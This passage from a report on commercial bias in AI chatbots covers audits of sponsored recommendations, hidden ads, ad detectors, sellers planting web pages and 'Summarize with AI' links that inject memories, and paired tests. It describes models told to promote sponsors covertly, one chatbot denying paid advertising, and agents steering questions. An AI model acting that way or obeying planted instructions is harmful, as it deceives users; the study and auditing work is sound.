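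### Faults in the test that made models look better

The Erlangen team at first got very different results from the original study. It traced the differences to three faults in its own software. None of the faults produced an error message, and all were compatible with the original paper's description of the method.

A second AI model judged whether each answer recommended the sponsor. The software limited the judge to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), so a judge that reasoned before answering ran out before reaching a verdict, and the software recorded every such case as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, while the team had expected about 65%.

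Some of the tested models sent their answers in a data field that the software didn't read. The software stored those answers as blank and never graded them, so these models seemed to mention sponsors less often than they did.

The judge could also see the tested model's private reasoning, which often repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. The judge counted this as disclosure, although the customer would not have seen it. The measured rate of concealed sponsorship was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original results.

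All three faults made the models look more honest than they were. Any audit that counts bad answers runs this risk, because an ungraded answer gets counted as a good one. Auditors can guard against it by reporting ungraded answers separately and by checking that the judge catches planted answers that obviously favour a sponsor.

Even the judges that worked gave different results on the same 1,000 answers from the open models. GPT-4o found sponsored recommendations in 47% of them, an open model called gpt-oss-120b in 65% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 71%. If a company used GPT-4o-mini before a fix and GPT-4o after it, the rate of sponsored recommendations would appear to fall by a third even if the fix did nothing. The company could avoid this by keeping the old answers and having the same judge grade both sets.

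### Asking for a comparison table

The Erlangen team also tested what customers could do for themselves. It added one of four short requests to the customer's message and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsor:

| What the customer adds | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
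| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The table request worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which was always the unsponsored one in this test. Asking for the cheapest flight, without requesting a table, worked nearly as well on the open models. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a table would help someone choosing a hotel for its quiet rooms or good breakfast. A table should still be useful because it puts the prices next to each other and lets customers ignore the model's recommendation, though it can't help if the model leaves out the best option.

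The team points out that this request reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations more than an instruction from the website to act only in the customer's interest, which cut them from 45% to 26%. That comparison is a little unfair, since only the customer's request mentioned the cheapest flight. Customers also have to suspect a bias before they think of asking. The team didn't test these requests with payday loans, where they would probably help less, because someone who can't pay the rent may not be comparing products.

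### Agents that choose or buy for the user

An agent is a model that acts for the user, for example by searching shops or placing an order. The user may never see the options it rejected, which makes bias harder to notice.

An agent can favour a sponsor through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. Li (2026) gives the example of a shopper choosing between two pairs of headphones in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. If the agent asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life, the shopper may truthfully answer "comfort" and get the more comfortable pair. But the shopper may care most about a feature the agent never mentioned, and the other pair may be better in that respect.

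Li tested whether a chatbot could favour a sponsor through the questions it asked simulated shoppers. GPT-6 Sol asked each shopper one question, and then a separate recommender that didn't know who the sponsor was chose a product. With a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsor's product in 40% of 40 cases. That share did not change when Li told GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from a sale but that the model should stay helpful. It rose to 70% when Li told GPT-6 Sol to avoid asking about the rival product's main strength. An AI judge checked 20 of those recommendations and found all of them consistent with what the shopper had said. An auditor would have to examine the questions as well as the recommendations to find the bias.

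The mild instruction had no effect, which is encouraging because GPT-6 Sol is newer than the models in the flight study. But it only had to ask a question here, and it might be more likely to follow the instruction if it made the recommendation too. All 40 cases also came from a single template.

Agents seem wary of advertising when nobody tells them to favour it. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had five models choose between two software tools at a time, one with a promotional description. Labelling that tool "Sponsored" reduced its share of choices by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the models. This part of the study was exploratory and covered only areas where promotional language had already worked well, so the effect may be a different size for other products. A general warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners affected only one model, Claude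 Sonnet 4.6.

Agents' wariness of sponsored options depends partly on whom they work for. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma in which the "Sponsored" label put agents off less when they were told in the system prompt that they were working for a booking platform. A travel site might therefore bias its agent somewhat towards sponsors just by telling it that it works for the site.

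Wariness also requires a label, and real ads often lack one. Pouryousef and colleagues examined public tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. In November 2026 they found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 openly accessible tool servers, or 0.57%. This is a lower bound because they couldn't examine servers that require a login. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% gave no sign that they were ads.

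Most of the ads the researchers could classify were affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission if the user buys something. Many of these may be harmless, because an operator can use affiliate links without changing which products the tool lists. But the agent often can't tell whether the operator changed the list, and about 65% of the links also hid their destination. Even when a tool labels an ad properly, the model can leave the label out of its answer. The study didn't measure how often this happens, because it recorded only what the tools sent to the agent. The researchers propose that tools mark each ad in a standard format, so that the user's software could display the label whatever the model wrote.

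## Whether readers and software notice hidden advertising

If a chatbot's answers contained hidden sponsorship, correction could begin only if a reader or a program noticed it. In experiments, most readers did not notice hidden advertising. Software detects it more often, but it does so by identifying writing that sounds like an advertisement, which doesn't establish that somebody paid for it.

### Products woven into the answers

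Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and advertised inside its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024, later published as *Ads That Talk Back*). Software inferred the topic of the conversation and the user's age, occupation and interests, picked a matching product, and prompted the model to mention it wherever relevant. Someone planning a trip to Seoul, for example, might read about Expedia.

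The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. Each model came in three versions: without ads, with unlabelled ads, and with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of every answer that contained an ad. The researchers divided 179 people in the United States among these six chatbots, so each group had only about 30 members, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants did three set tasks, such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, and one of their own choice. They then chatted freely for a few minutes and rated the chatbot before the survey mentioned advertising.

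Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of the people shown ads noticed that the chatbot was naming products or brands, but fewer realised that it was advertising them. One participant assumed that it had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references. The ad label didn't help much, because about half of the people who had it didn't notice it. Only two to four people clicked on it (the researchers' accounts differ).

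GPT-4o with unlabelled ads got the best ratings of all six chatbots for helpfulness, credibility, convincingness and relevance. Labelling the ads lowered its ratings on every quality, though people still found it more helpful and credible than GPT-4o without ads. With groups this small, some of these differences may be due to chance, and it would be odd if advertising really made the answers more helpful. But a company that relied on such ratings in an A/B test would have seen no sign of a problem and had a reason to leave out the label.

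Once participants understood what was happening, many called advertising in a chatbot's answers manipulative or intrusive, and some felt tricked. About 18 asked the chatbot about the ads, and one participant complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. Asking is a poor test because a chatbot without a sponsor would also deny it.

Real hidden advertising could be harder to notice than the ads in this study. The chatbot advertised in every answer that was even remotely relevant, and named products about eight times per conversation. Almost all participants had used ChatGPT before, and the researchers think many of them spotted the ads because this chatbot behaved differently.

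### Choosing a book with a biased chatbot

Tang and colleagues' participants weren't shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a large catalogue and could keep it or exchange it for a dollar. The researchers had chosen a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so these were no better or worse than the rest on average. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot built on one of five recent models.

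| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

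The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were, averaged over all participants. The scores are low mainly because people who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly promoting chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the books they named, on average. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but participants still picked sponsored books nearly twice as often as with the search page.

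The score for labelled books is hard to interpret because participants who saw a "Sponsored" label may have thought that open promotion didn't count as bias. The labels and warning had no statistically significant effect on what people chose (a fall from 61.2% to 55.5%).

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a more encouraging experiment, in which disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. The disclosure came before the conversation, and 79% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards, so it was probably more noticeable than a small link under an answer. But users' memories can be unreliable, since 29.5% of the participants who had seen no label said they remembered one telling them that they were talking to an AI.

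Salvi and colleagues asked every participant about bias, but no chatbot company asks its users about it after each purchase. If 14.6% of real users noticed hidden promotion and 5% of those complained, only about 7 users in 1,000 would report it. The 5% is the reporting rate from this report's invented example of 1,000 wrong answers. The complaints would go to the company running the chatbot, which might have sold the sponsorship.

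### What training on people's preferences would reward

Companies could also ask people to compare answers that contain ads, and train chatbots on their choices. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, collected 18,576 judgements of this kind. They matched each of 258 conversations with one ad and made four versions of the conversation, each with the ad in a different place. People compared two versions at a time, judging among other things which they preferred overall and in which the ad was easier to notice. They did this once with unlabelled ads and once with ads marked as sponsored.

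The comparisons therefore show where people would rather have an ad, but not which ads they like or whether they would prefer none. The researchers turned the choices into scores that add up to about 1 in each column, so a position that people neither favoured nor avoided would score 0.25:

| Position of the ad | Unlabelled: preferred | Unlabelled: noticeable | Labelled: preferred | Labelled: noticeable |
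|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.802 | 0.176 | 0.605 |
| Early in the answer | 0.234 | 0.046 | 0.209 | 0.200 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.017 | 0.252 | 0.105 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.136 | 0.364 | 0.091 |

The chance that one position beats another is its score divided by the sum of both scores, leaving aside ties and the order in which people saw the two versions. An unlabelled ad late in the answer would therefore beat one before the answer 73% of the time (0.352 / 0.484).

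People liked unlabelled ads best late in the answer, where they were hardest to notice. They liked labelled ads best after the answer, where they were also the least noticeable, by a small margin. When people chose which version had the more noticeable ad and which was better overall, they picked the same version only about a third of the time. They probably disliked being interrupted and didn't want to be deceived, but a reward signal based on their choices would record only which version they preferred. If the ads were unlabelled, training on that signal would teach a model to put them inside the answer, where few readers would notice them.

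This preference is regular enough for a model to learn. After training on some of the comparisons, Qwen3-8B, a small model, correctly predicted 55.8% of the remaining judgements about unlabelled ads, up from 36.5% before training. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts (either version or a tie) would get a third right. Eight leading models without this training all did worse than the trained Qwen3-8B.

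There is no evidence that any company trains a chatbot on such comparisons. The judgements also came from a small group of university students and researchers, numbering 12 in one part of the paper and about 30 in another. Still, they suggest that a company should require ad labels before it trains on people's preferences. When ads are labelled, people prefer them after the answer, much as ChatGPT places them, so training on those preferences would be fairly safe. Training on unlabelled ads first could teach the model a placement that it would then have to unlearn.

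### Software that looks for ads

A program can check far more answers for hidden ads than people can. According to *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), Sebastian Schmidt and colleagues built an early dataset for training such programs in 2024. They collected 11,303 answers from the search chatbots Microsoft Copilot and YouChat and had GPT-4 insert ads into 6,401 of them. They then tested whether two small language models, trained for the task, and several larger ones could find the ads.

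Heineking and colleagues used a 2025 successor dataset with 44,727 answers from four services, of which 13,996 contained inserted ads. They trained seven detectors on part of it and tested them on 1,904 answers with ads and 4,316 without. Then they had AI models rewrite the ads in four other styles, leaving the products and the surrounding answers unchanged. Each style was either open or subtle and appealed to either emotion or reason.

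These are the results for five of the seven detectors. The third column covers ads that newer models wrote in a subtle, factual style, which was the hardest combination to detect for six of the seven. The last column is calculated from each detector's published precision, which is the share of its alerts that are correct.

| Detector | Original ads caught | Subtler ads caught | Ad-free answers wrongly flagged |
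|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, judging each word in context | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| BERT, judging each word in context | 98.3% | 90.5% | 0.6% |
| ModernBERT, judging pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% | 1.6% |
| MPNet, judging pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% | 0.3% |
| Random forest, using only which words occur | 91.4% | 43.0% | 5.3% |

The change of style barely affected the best detector, and most of the language models were better at finding openly emotional ads than the ads they had trained on. The random forest's success rate fell by more than half. That is a problem because an ad blocker might have to run on a phone, and the random forest is one of the two detectors light enough for almost any phone. A blocker would also need to find exactly where an ad begins and ends. The best detector exactly marked 82% of the separate parts of the original ads, such as the product's name,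 but only 69% of those in the subtler ads.

If hidden ads are rare, false alarms are a problem, as they are when OpenAI counts rare signs of distress. Nearly a third of the test answers contained an ad, but if only one in 1,000 real answers did, fewer than a third of even the best detector's alerts would be correct.

The test also suited the detectors because the ads were extra passages that a model had added to finished answers. Heineking and colleagues plan to study answers written from the start to favour an advertiser, which may contain much less for a detector to find.

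### Promotional wording isn't proof of payment

The researchers inserted the ads in these datasets themselves, without payment from advertisers, so they knew which answers contained ads when they trained and scored the detectors. The detectors learned to recognise promotional writing, and they would flag the same words in an answer that nobody had sponsored. The researchers could only assume that the "ad-free" answers contained no advertising, because those answers came from commercial services whose contracts and system prompts they couldn't see.

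A chatbot can praise a product even when nobody has paid for it, because it was trained on many web pages that praise products. Tang and colleagues found that participants couldn't tell whether a brand appeared because of a payment or because of a pattern the model had learned in training. They point out that this also makes auditing harder. An auditor who sees only the answer can't tell the difference either, however carefully they read it.

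A program that reads only a chatbot's text can't distinguish a paid recommendation from an unpaid one with the same wording, and a better detector wouldn't change this. If one chatbot writes that a hotel is quiet, clean and close to the station because the hotel paid, and another writes the same sentence based on guests' reviews, the program has to give both the same score.

Suspicion alone is equally weak evidence of hidden advertising. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay by a security expert and a data scientist, describes "rampant speculation" among users who believed they saw paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had announced plans for advertising by then but hadn't started showing ads. These users had no proof of payment, and there is still no good evidence that they were right. But their complaints would have looked much the same if a sponsor had paid, so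 a company could easily dismiss a justified complaint along with the mistaken ones. Proving payment requires a contract, a payment record or an instruction to the model to favour the sponsor.

Leaving out a competitor is even harder to detect. In an invented example, a shopper asks a chatbot for three good running shoes. One brand normally appears in 60% of answers, but a rival pays to have it mentioned less, and it then appears in 20%. Each answer still names three decent shoes, may be accurate in every detail, and contains no promotional sentence to flag. The missing brand would have been absent from 40% of answers anyway, so neither the shopper nor a detector can find the omission by reading one answer. Tests that compare answers with and without the sponsor's instruction could reveal it.

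## Sellers who shape what chatbots recommend

A seller can get its brand into a chatbot's answers without paying the company that runs the chatbot, by writing the web pages that the chatbot reads before answering or hiring a firm to write them. The chatbot's maker earns nothing from this and may not know about it, so its contracts and system prompts would contain no proof of payment. Marketers call getting brands into AI answers generative engine optimization, or GEO.

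### How a seller's page becomes a recommendation

When someone asks a chatbot with web search which liver tablets are best, the model condenses the pages it retrieves into one answer with a few links. Shoppers know how seriously to take a company's claim on its own website that its tablets are the best, but the same claim can look like an independent verdict in a chatbot's answer.

The links are of limited help. An audit of product recommendations, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), found that Gemini attached citations to a median of 39% of the text in its answers. The sources also differed between chatbots and between repeated requests. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites another audit, in which nearly 30% of the websites that Google's AI Overviews used as sources did not appear on the first page of ordinary search results.

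Many of the cited pages are lists in which a company ranks its own product. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* covers 18,084 questions about software on six search and AI platforms. Between 34% and 47% of the lists the platforms cited were self-promotional. Of those, 87% put the company's own product first and only 16% clearly disclosed who was behind the list. Marketing firms produced the study, and its results may not apply to other products, since few have as many company blogs as software.

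*User First Intelligence* also mentions experiments in which AI search engines favored independent sources over brands' own pages. That should protect shoppers from company blogs, but it gives sellers a reason to disguise their advertising as independent opinion. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that peptide sellers flooded a Reddit forum for biohackers with posts for this purpose.

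A seller can change a chatbot's recommendation without writing most of the pages it reads. Suppose a chatbot reads eight reviews of running shoes and recommends the brand they rank first most often. Five honest reviewers each prefer a different brand, while one seller has planted the other three reviews. The seller's brand wins with three votes, against one for each of the others. Real models don't simply count votes, but any system that treats agreement between pages as evidence has this weakness if it can't tell that the pages have the same author.

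### From early experiments to current chatbots

*GEO* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and found that rewriting a page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) was one of several laboratory studies to show that specially written text could move a product up an AI's ranking. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) found that tricks that work in one setting often fail in another, and that competitors who also use them can cancel out the gains.

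Wording can still matter a lot when products are otherwise alike. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product on a real website. The versions had the same specifications and almost the same price, but different descriptions and reviews. The version written with one particular method, out of five rewriting methods tested, came first for 76% of the brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. If the wording made no difference, it would have come first about 17% of the time.

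This is close to a best case for the seller. The researchers gave the chatbots the addresses of all six pages, so the text didn't have to compete for a place in the search results. They had also tuned the winning method partly on ChatGPT's rankings. The method didn't work on every model. Claude, which received the text directly rather than as web pages, ranked the same versions last on average.

### A network of 3,755 accounts

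Real sellers have to get their pages found, and in *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a Chinese network does this for paying clients. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a generative engine optimisation (GEO) firm, identified the accounts that published them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients. They found 3,755 accounts on three platforms. In the 1,985 they analysed, they identified 466,357 articles as probable paid promotion, mostly for ordinary goods and services. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the typical account had nine followers, so it must have relied on search engines and chatbots to find readers.

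In October 2026 the researchers asked nine AI assistants for recommendations in categories the network was targeting. They traced the cited pages in three ways, from strict to loose. The table gives the results for five of the assistants. The last two columns come from a separate set of 14 questions.

| Assistant | Cited pages by a network account | Including likely copies | Including any page that names the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leading brand |
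|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Across all nine, the network's share of cited pages was between 4.5% and 20%. The higher figure includes genuine coverage of the clients, which could account for everything in ChatGPT's row. The rate for Baidu's Wenxin is probably high because it often cites Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, which the network uses heavily.

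Answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands 68% of the time. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without the campaign, so their rate, which looks good for lesser-known companies, may not be due to it. Clients that published more articles weren't named more often, which is a reason to doubt that the articles had a strong and consistent effect. A better test would compare the clients with similar brands that hadn't bought articles.

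In one case the researchers could follow a single claim. The network had published 1,185 articles naming a client's bicycle brand, many of which called it the "king" in a ranking of one king and four queens among bicycle makers. Wenxin repeated the ranking in two of three answers, and Gemini did too. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion, so chatbots can sometimes identify promotional claims in their sources.

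In March 2026 a national television programme in China showed a GEO service getting assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist. The number of the network's accounts publishing each month didn't fall afterwards, but its articles changed. Those with titles promising a ranking fell from 50% of its articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% by September 2026, as other formats such as buyers' questions replaced them. The researchers can't tell whether the network was avoiding detection or its clients wanted something new. In either case, a chatbot company's filter for top-ten lists would have stopped working within months.

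### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested how easily he could influence chatbots' answers. He wrote a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that had never taken place. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating his claim within 24 hours, but Claude did not repeat it.

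This was easy because nobody else had written about the subject. But Germain also found cases that mattered more, such as an AI answer that described a brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects.

Lily Ray, a search marketing consultant, tipped Germain off about the problem, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Neither users nor the companies' own monitoring brought it to public attention. Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about it and were working on it. They had had time to notice, since PPC Land reports that marketers had documented self-promotional lists in AI Overviews by May 2025.

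After the BBC published the story on 18 February, Gizmodo asked the question again. Google's summary now stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT listed hypothetical champions, with a different journalist at the top, and in response to further questions it described Germain's title as a hoax. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026), a newsletter item from 24 February, reported that the trick still worked on Google's AI Overviews. Both reports could be right, because these summaries vary from one search to the next.

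Where the answer did change, the chatbots had probably just found newer pages, as with Full Fact's fact checks, and the companies may not have fixed anything. Google's new summary referred to reports that someone had tricked AI systems with a fake hot-dog ranking, and ChatGPT linked to coverage of the experiment.

Germain had also invented some traffic police officers who were famous for hula-hooping. His interviewer at Scientific American searched for them while they were talking, which accidentally provided a better retest, and the AI Overview presented them as real. The same trick on the same kind of page still worked after the hot-dog story had become famous, so whatever corrected the hot-dog answer had, at best, fixed only that answer.

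Google made a more general change in May, when it extended its spam policy to cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* (Schwartz) compares the old and new wording. Google says the change only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to Ticong (2026) in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, but if so, those rules hadn't stopped Germain. A policy gives Google grounds to penalise websites that manipulate AI responses, but it doesn't help Google's software recognise them.

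Self-promotion shows some signs of having become less effective. Ray herself argued in June, in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026), that Google now seems to decide separately whether to cite a page and whether to recommend its author, so a company that ranks itself first may get a link while a rival from its own list gets the recommendation. *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes the same effect in a four-month experiment by the marketing software company Ahrefs. In September the marketing company Scrunch reported that citing a brand's own list was associated with a rise in mentions of the brand from 19% to 39%, but in recommendations only from 4% to 7% (Rijo, 2026, *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*). These firms all work in search marketing, and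 none of their results shows what Google changed, if anything.

Planting a claim can still work. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment reported in October, eight months after Germain's. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and within a week four tools were citing it. Posts on other topics mostly failed. A likely reason is that posts about an invented concept, like those about journalists' hot-dog records, have no other pages to compete with.

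### Preferences planted in memory

Sellers can also try to influence what a chatbot remembers about a user. Many assistants keep facts and preferences from one conversation to the next, so a vegetarian, for instance, needn't mention their diet every time. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were abusing this feature through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant does so, it may favour that company weeks later, when the user has forgotten about clicking the button.

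Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different examples from 31 real businesses, in fields that included health and finance. These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked or what share of attempts worked, but it says that success varied between assistants and over time.

Detection worked here because the researchers examined the links rather than the chatbots' answers. Each link contains the instruction that plants the memory, and it shows who benefits and where the fault lies. Nothing in an answer that recommends a decent accounting program shows that a memory was planted. An outside audit using new accounts would also miss the problem, because new accounts have no memories.

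Some of Microsoft's protections for Copilot could work as a general fix. One blocks requests that resemble earlier ones, though a seller may get around it by changing the wording. Another separates the user's instructions from outside content, which is more promising because it doesn't depend on recognising particular phrases. But it is difficult to apply to requests from a button, which arrive as if the user had typed them.

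Microsoft retested and says that "in multiple cases" it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It doesn't say how many cases it tried or how many still worked. The statement covers only Copilot, although the links also targeted ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Blocking new instructions also doesn't delete those already saved. Microsoft advises users to check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, which few people will do unless they suspect something.

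### Preferences learned in training

A chatbot can favour a brand even if no seller has planted content. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tested 102 models on brands in 42 categories. When asked to name a running shoe brand, the models usually answered Nike, but when asked for a recommendation and then a final choice, they usually picked Brooks. The most common answer differed between naming and choosing in 26 categories, often shifting from the market leader to a smaller or more specialised brand.

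To find out where this came from, Parikh examined three open model families whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The biggest and most consistent change came when the models learned which of two answers people or other models would rate higher. At that stage, the chance of choosing the recommended brand over the obvious one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet in the 260,000 pairs of answers used for one family, Parikh found only three preferred answers that named the recommended brand in reply to a relevant request.

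The models may have acquired general brand preferences from the AI systems that rated the answers used in training. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train one of the three models, and that training moved the model's choices about 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. If this explanation is right, a company can't remove the preference by deleting a few advertisements from its training data.

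Most of these preferences don't obviously benefit the company that made the model. The exception is that Anthropic's models recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models did so in 15%. This is a large commercial bias, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's models, by contrast, recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

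Parikh's questions were short and asked for a single name, so the results may not apply to a shopper who describes a budget and an injured knee. A study by Xi Chu and Yupeng Hou, which Parikh cites, also found a preference for well-known brands when the products' specifications were identical.

A tester can separate these causes by switching features off. Suppose a chatbot recommends a brand in 10% of answers with web search and memory off, 35% with search on, and 60% with both search and a particular user's memory on. The first 10% reflects training, the next 25 points come from what the chatbot finds on the web, and the last 25 come from that user's memory. Retraining would do little about the web pages or the memory. The tester also has to check that the chatbot searched. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search, it answered all 42 brand questions without searching.

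## Mechanisms that would make correction reliable

Switching off a chatbot's web search or memory helps a tester find out why it recommends a brand. Switching off its advertising could similarly test whether ads influence its answers. That would help testers detect hidden sponsorship, which is most likely to escape correction at the detection stage. Factual errors and sycophancy are easier to notice, but they can survive a fix or return with a new model, so they mainly need better retests.

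### A test with the advertising switched off

In a paired test, a company asks its chatbot the same shopping questions with advertising on and off, randomly assigning users or requests to each version. It counts how often each version recommends the brands that advertise. Everything else is the same, so a difference too big to be chance must come from the advertising, and nobody has to prove that a sponsor paid for a particular answer.

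*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) defines commercial influence as the chance that a system recommends a product when somebody intervenes for commercial reasons, minus the chance that it would have done so without the intervention. This definition also covers a company that favours its own products and a seller who plants web pages. Those cases need separate tests, because switching off the ads measures only the effect of the ads.

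Social networks have run similar experiments. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, mention that X compared its algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and that Meta ran experiments varying how much its algorithms curated what people saw. They consider such experiments the best evidence of what an algorithm does, but companies rarely run them and can refuse to. OpenAI's figures on users' trust in ChatGPT can't replace such experiments.

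Outsiders could try a rougher version, because free users of ChatGPT can switch ads off. They would create simulated accounts, switch ads off in a random half and ask every account the same questions. Morosini and colleagues used a related design on X just after the 2024 American election. They ran 1,120 accounts controlled by AI models, each following one of 14 written personas. Accounts with the same persona had identical instructions, but some gave X a different age, gender or location, so the researchers could attribute differences in their feeds to that one detail. These details had little effect on average, but they changed the feed for some personas, not always in the same direction. A chatbot could likewise favour an advertiser only when talking to certain users, and a test that reported only the average could miss it.

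Free users who switch ads off also get fewer messages and tools, so OpenAI would have to confirm that the same model answers users with and without ads. Otherwise, outsiders might mistake a difference between models for an effect of advertising.

Even a perfectly run paired test can miss some bias, because it detects only the influences that the switch turns off. Suppose a company considered advertising revenue when it chose which model to release. Any resulting preference would be in the weights, so it would affect both groups equally and the test would find no difference. To detect that preference, someone would have to read the company's launch criteria or compare the model with one chosen without revenue figures. The test is still worth running, because it would detect an instruction to favour sponsors or a search tool that uses advertisers' product lists, as long as the switch turns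 those off too.

Counting brand names also misses changes in how a chatbot describes the brands. The chatbot could recommend a hotel chain as often as before but stop mentioning its cancellation fees. Qiu and Mei treat this framing as a separate kind of influence, harder to detect than a product mention. Graders should therefore compare the descriptions too, without knowing which version of the chatbot wrote them.

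### How many answers a paired test needs

The smaller the effect of advertising, the more answers a tester needs. If a brand's recommendation rate is p₁ without advertising and p₂ with it, the usual estimate of the number of answers needed from each version is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when advertising has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 20% to 22%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004, or about 6,500.

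| Recommendation rate without and with advertising | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 20%, 30% | 290 |
| 20%, 25% | 1,090 |
| 20%, 22% | 6,500 |
| 20%, 21% | 25,600 |

A two-point rise would give a hotel chain a tenth more recommendations, which could be worth a lot of money. Collecting 13,000 answers in total is practical for outsiders, since the audit that used 91 simulated accounts to study ChatGPT's ads covered nearly ten times as many conversations.

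The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if the tester keeps repeating a few prompts. Suppose advertising raises the chain's rate by 40 percentage points on one prompt in 20 and has no effect on the rest, for an average rise of 2 points. A tester who asked 20 prompts 325 times each would get 6,500 answers from each version but would have a 36% chance of missing every affected prompt. Asking 650 prompts 10 times each would give the same number of answers and include about 32 affected prompts. The tester might still need somewhat more than 6,500 answers, but new prompts would help far more than further repeats.

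Testing many brands separately also produces false alarms. If advertising has no effect and a tester checks 100 brands, about five will seem to benefit by chance. A stricter threshold can cut the risk of any false alarm to about 5%, but the test then needs roughly 15,500 answers from each version. It would take less work to check first whether advertisers as a group come up more often, and to test single brands only if they do.

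The tester should also add a third version with an instruction to favour a sponsor. If the software finds no bias in that version, the measurement is faulty, as it was when the Erlangen team's judge ran out of tokens.

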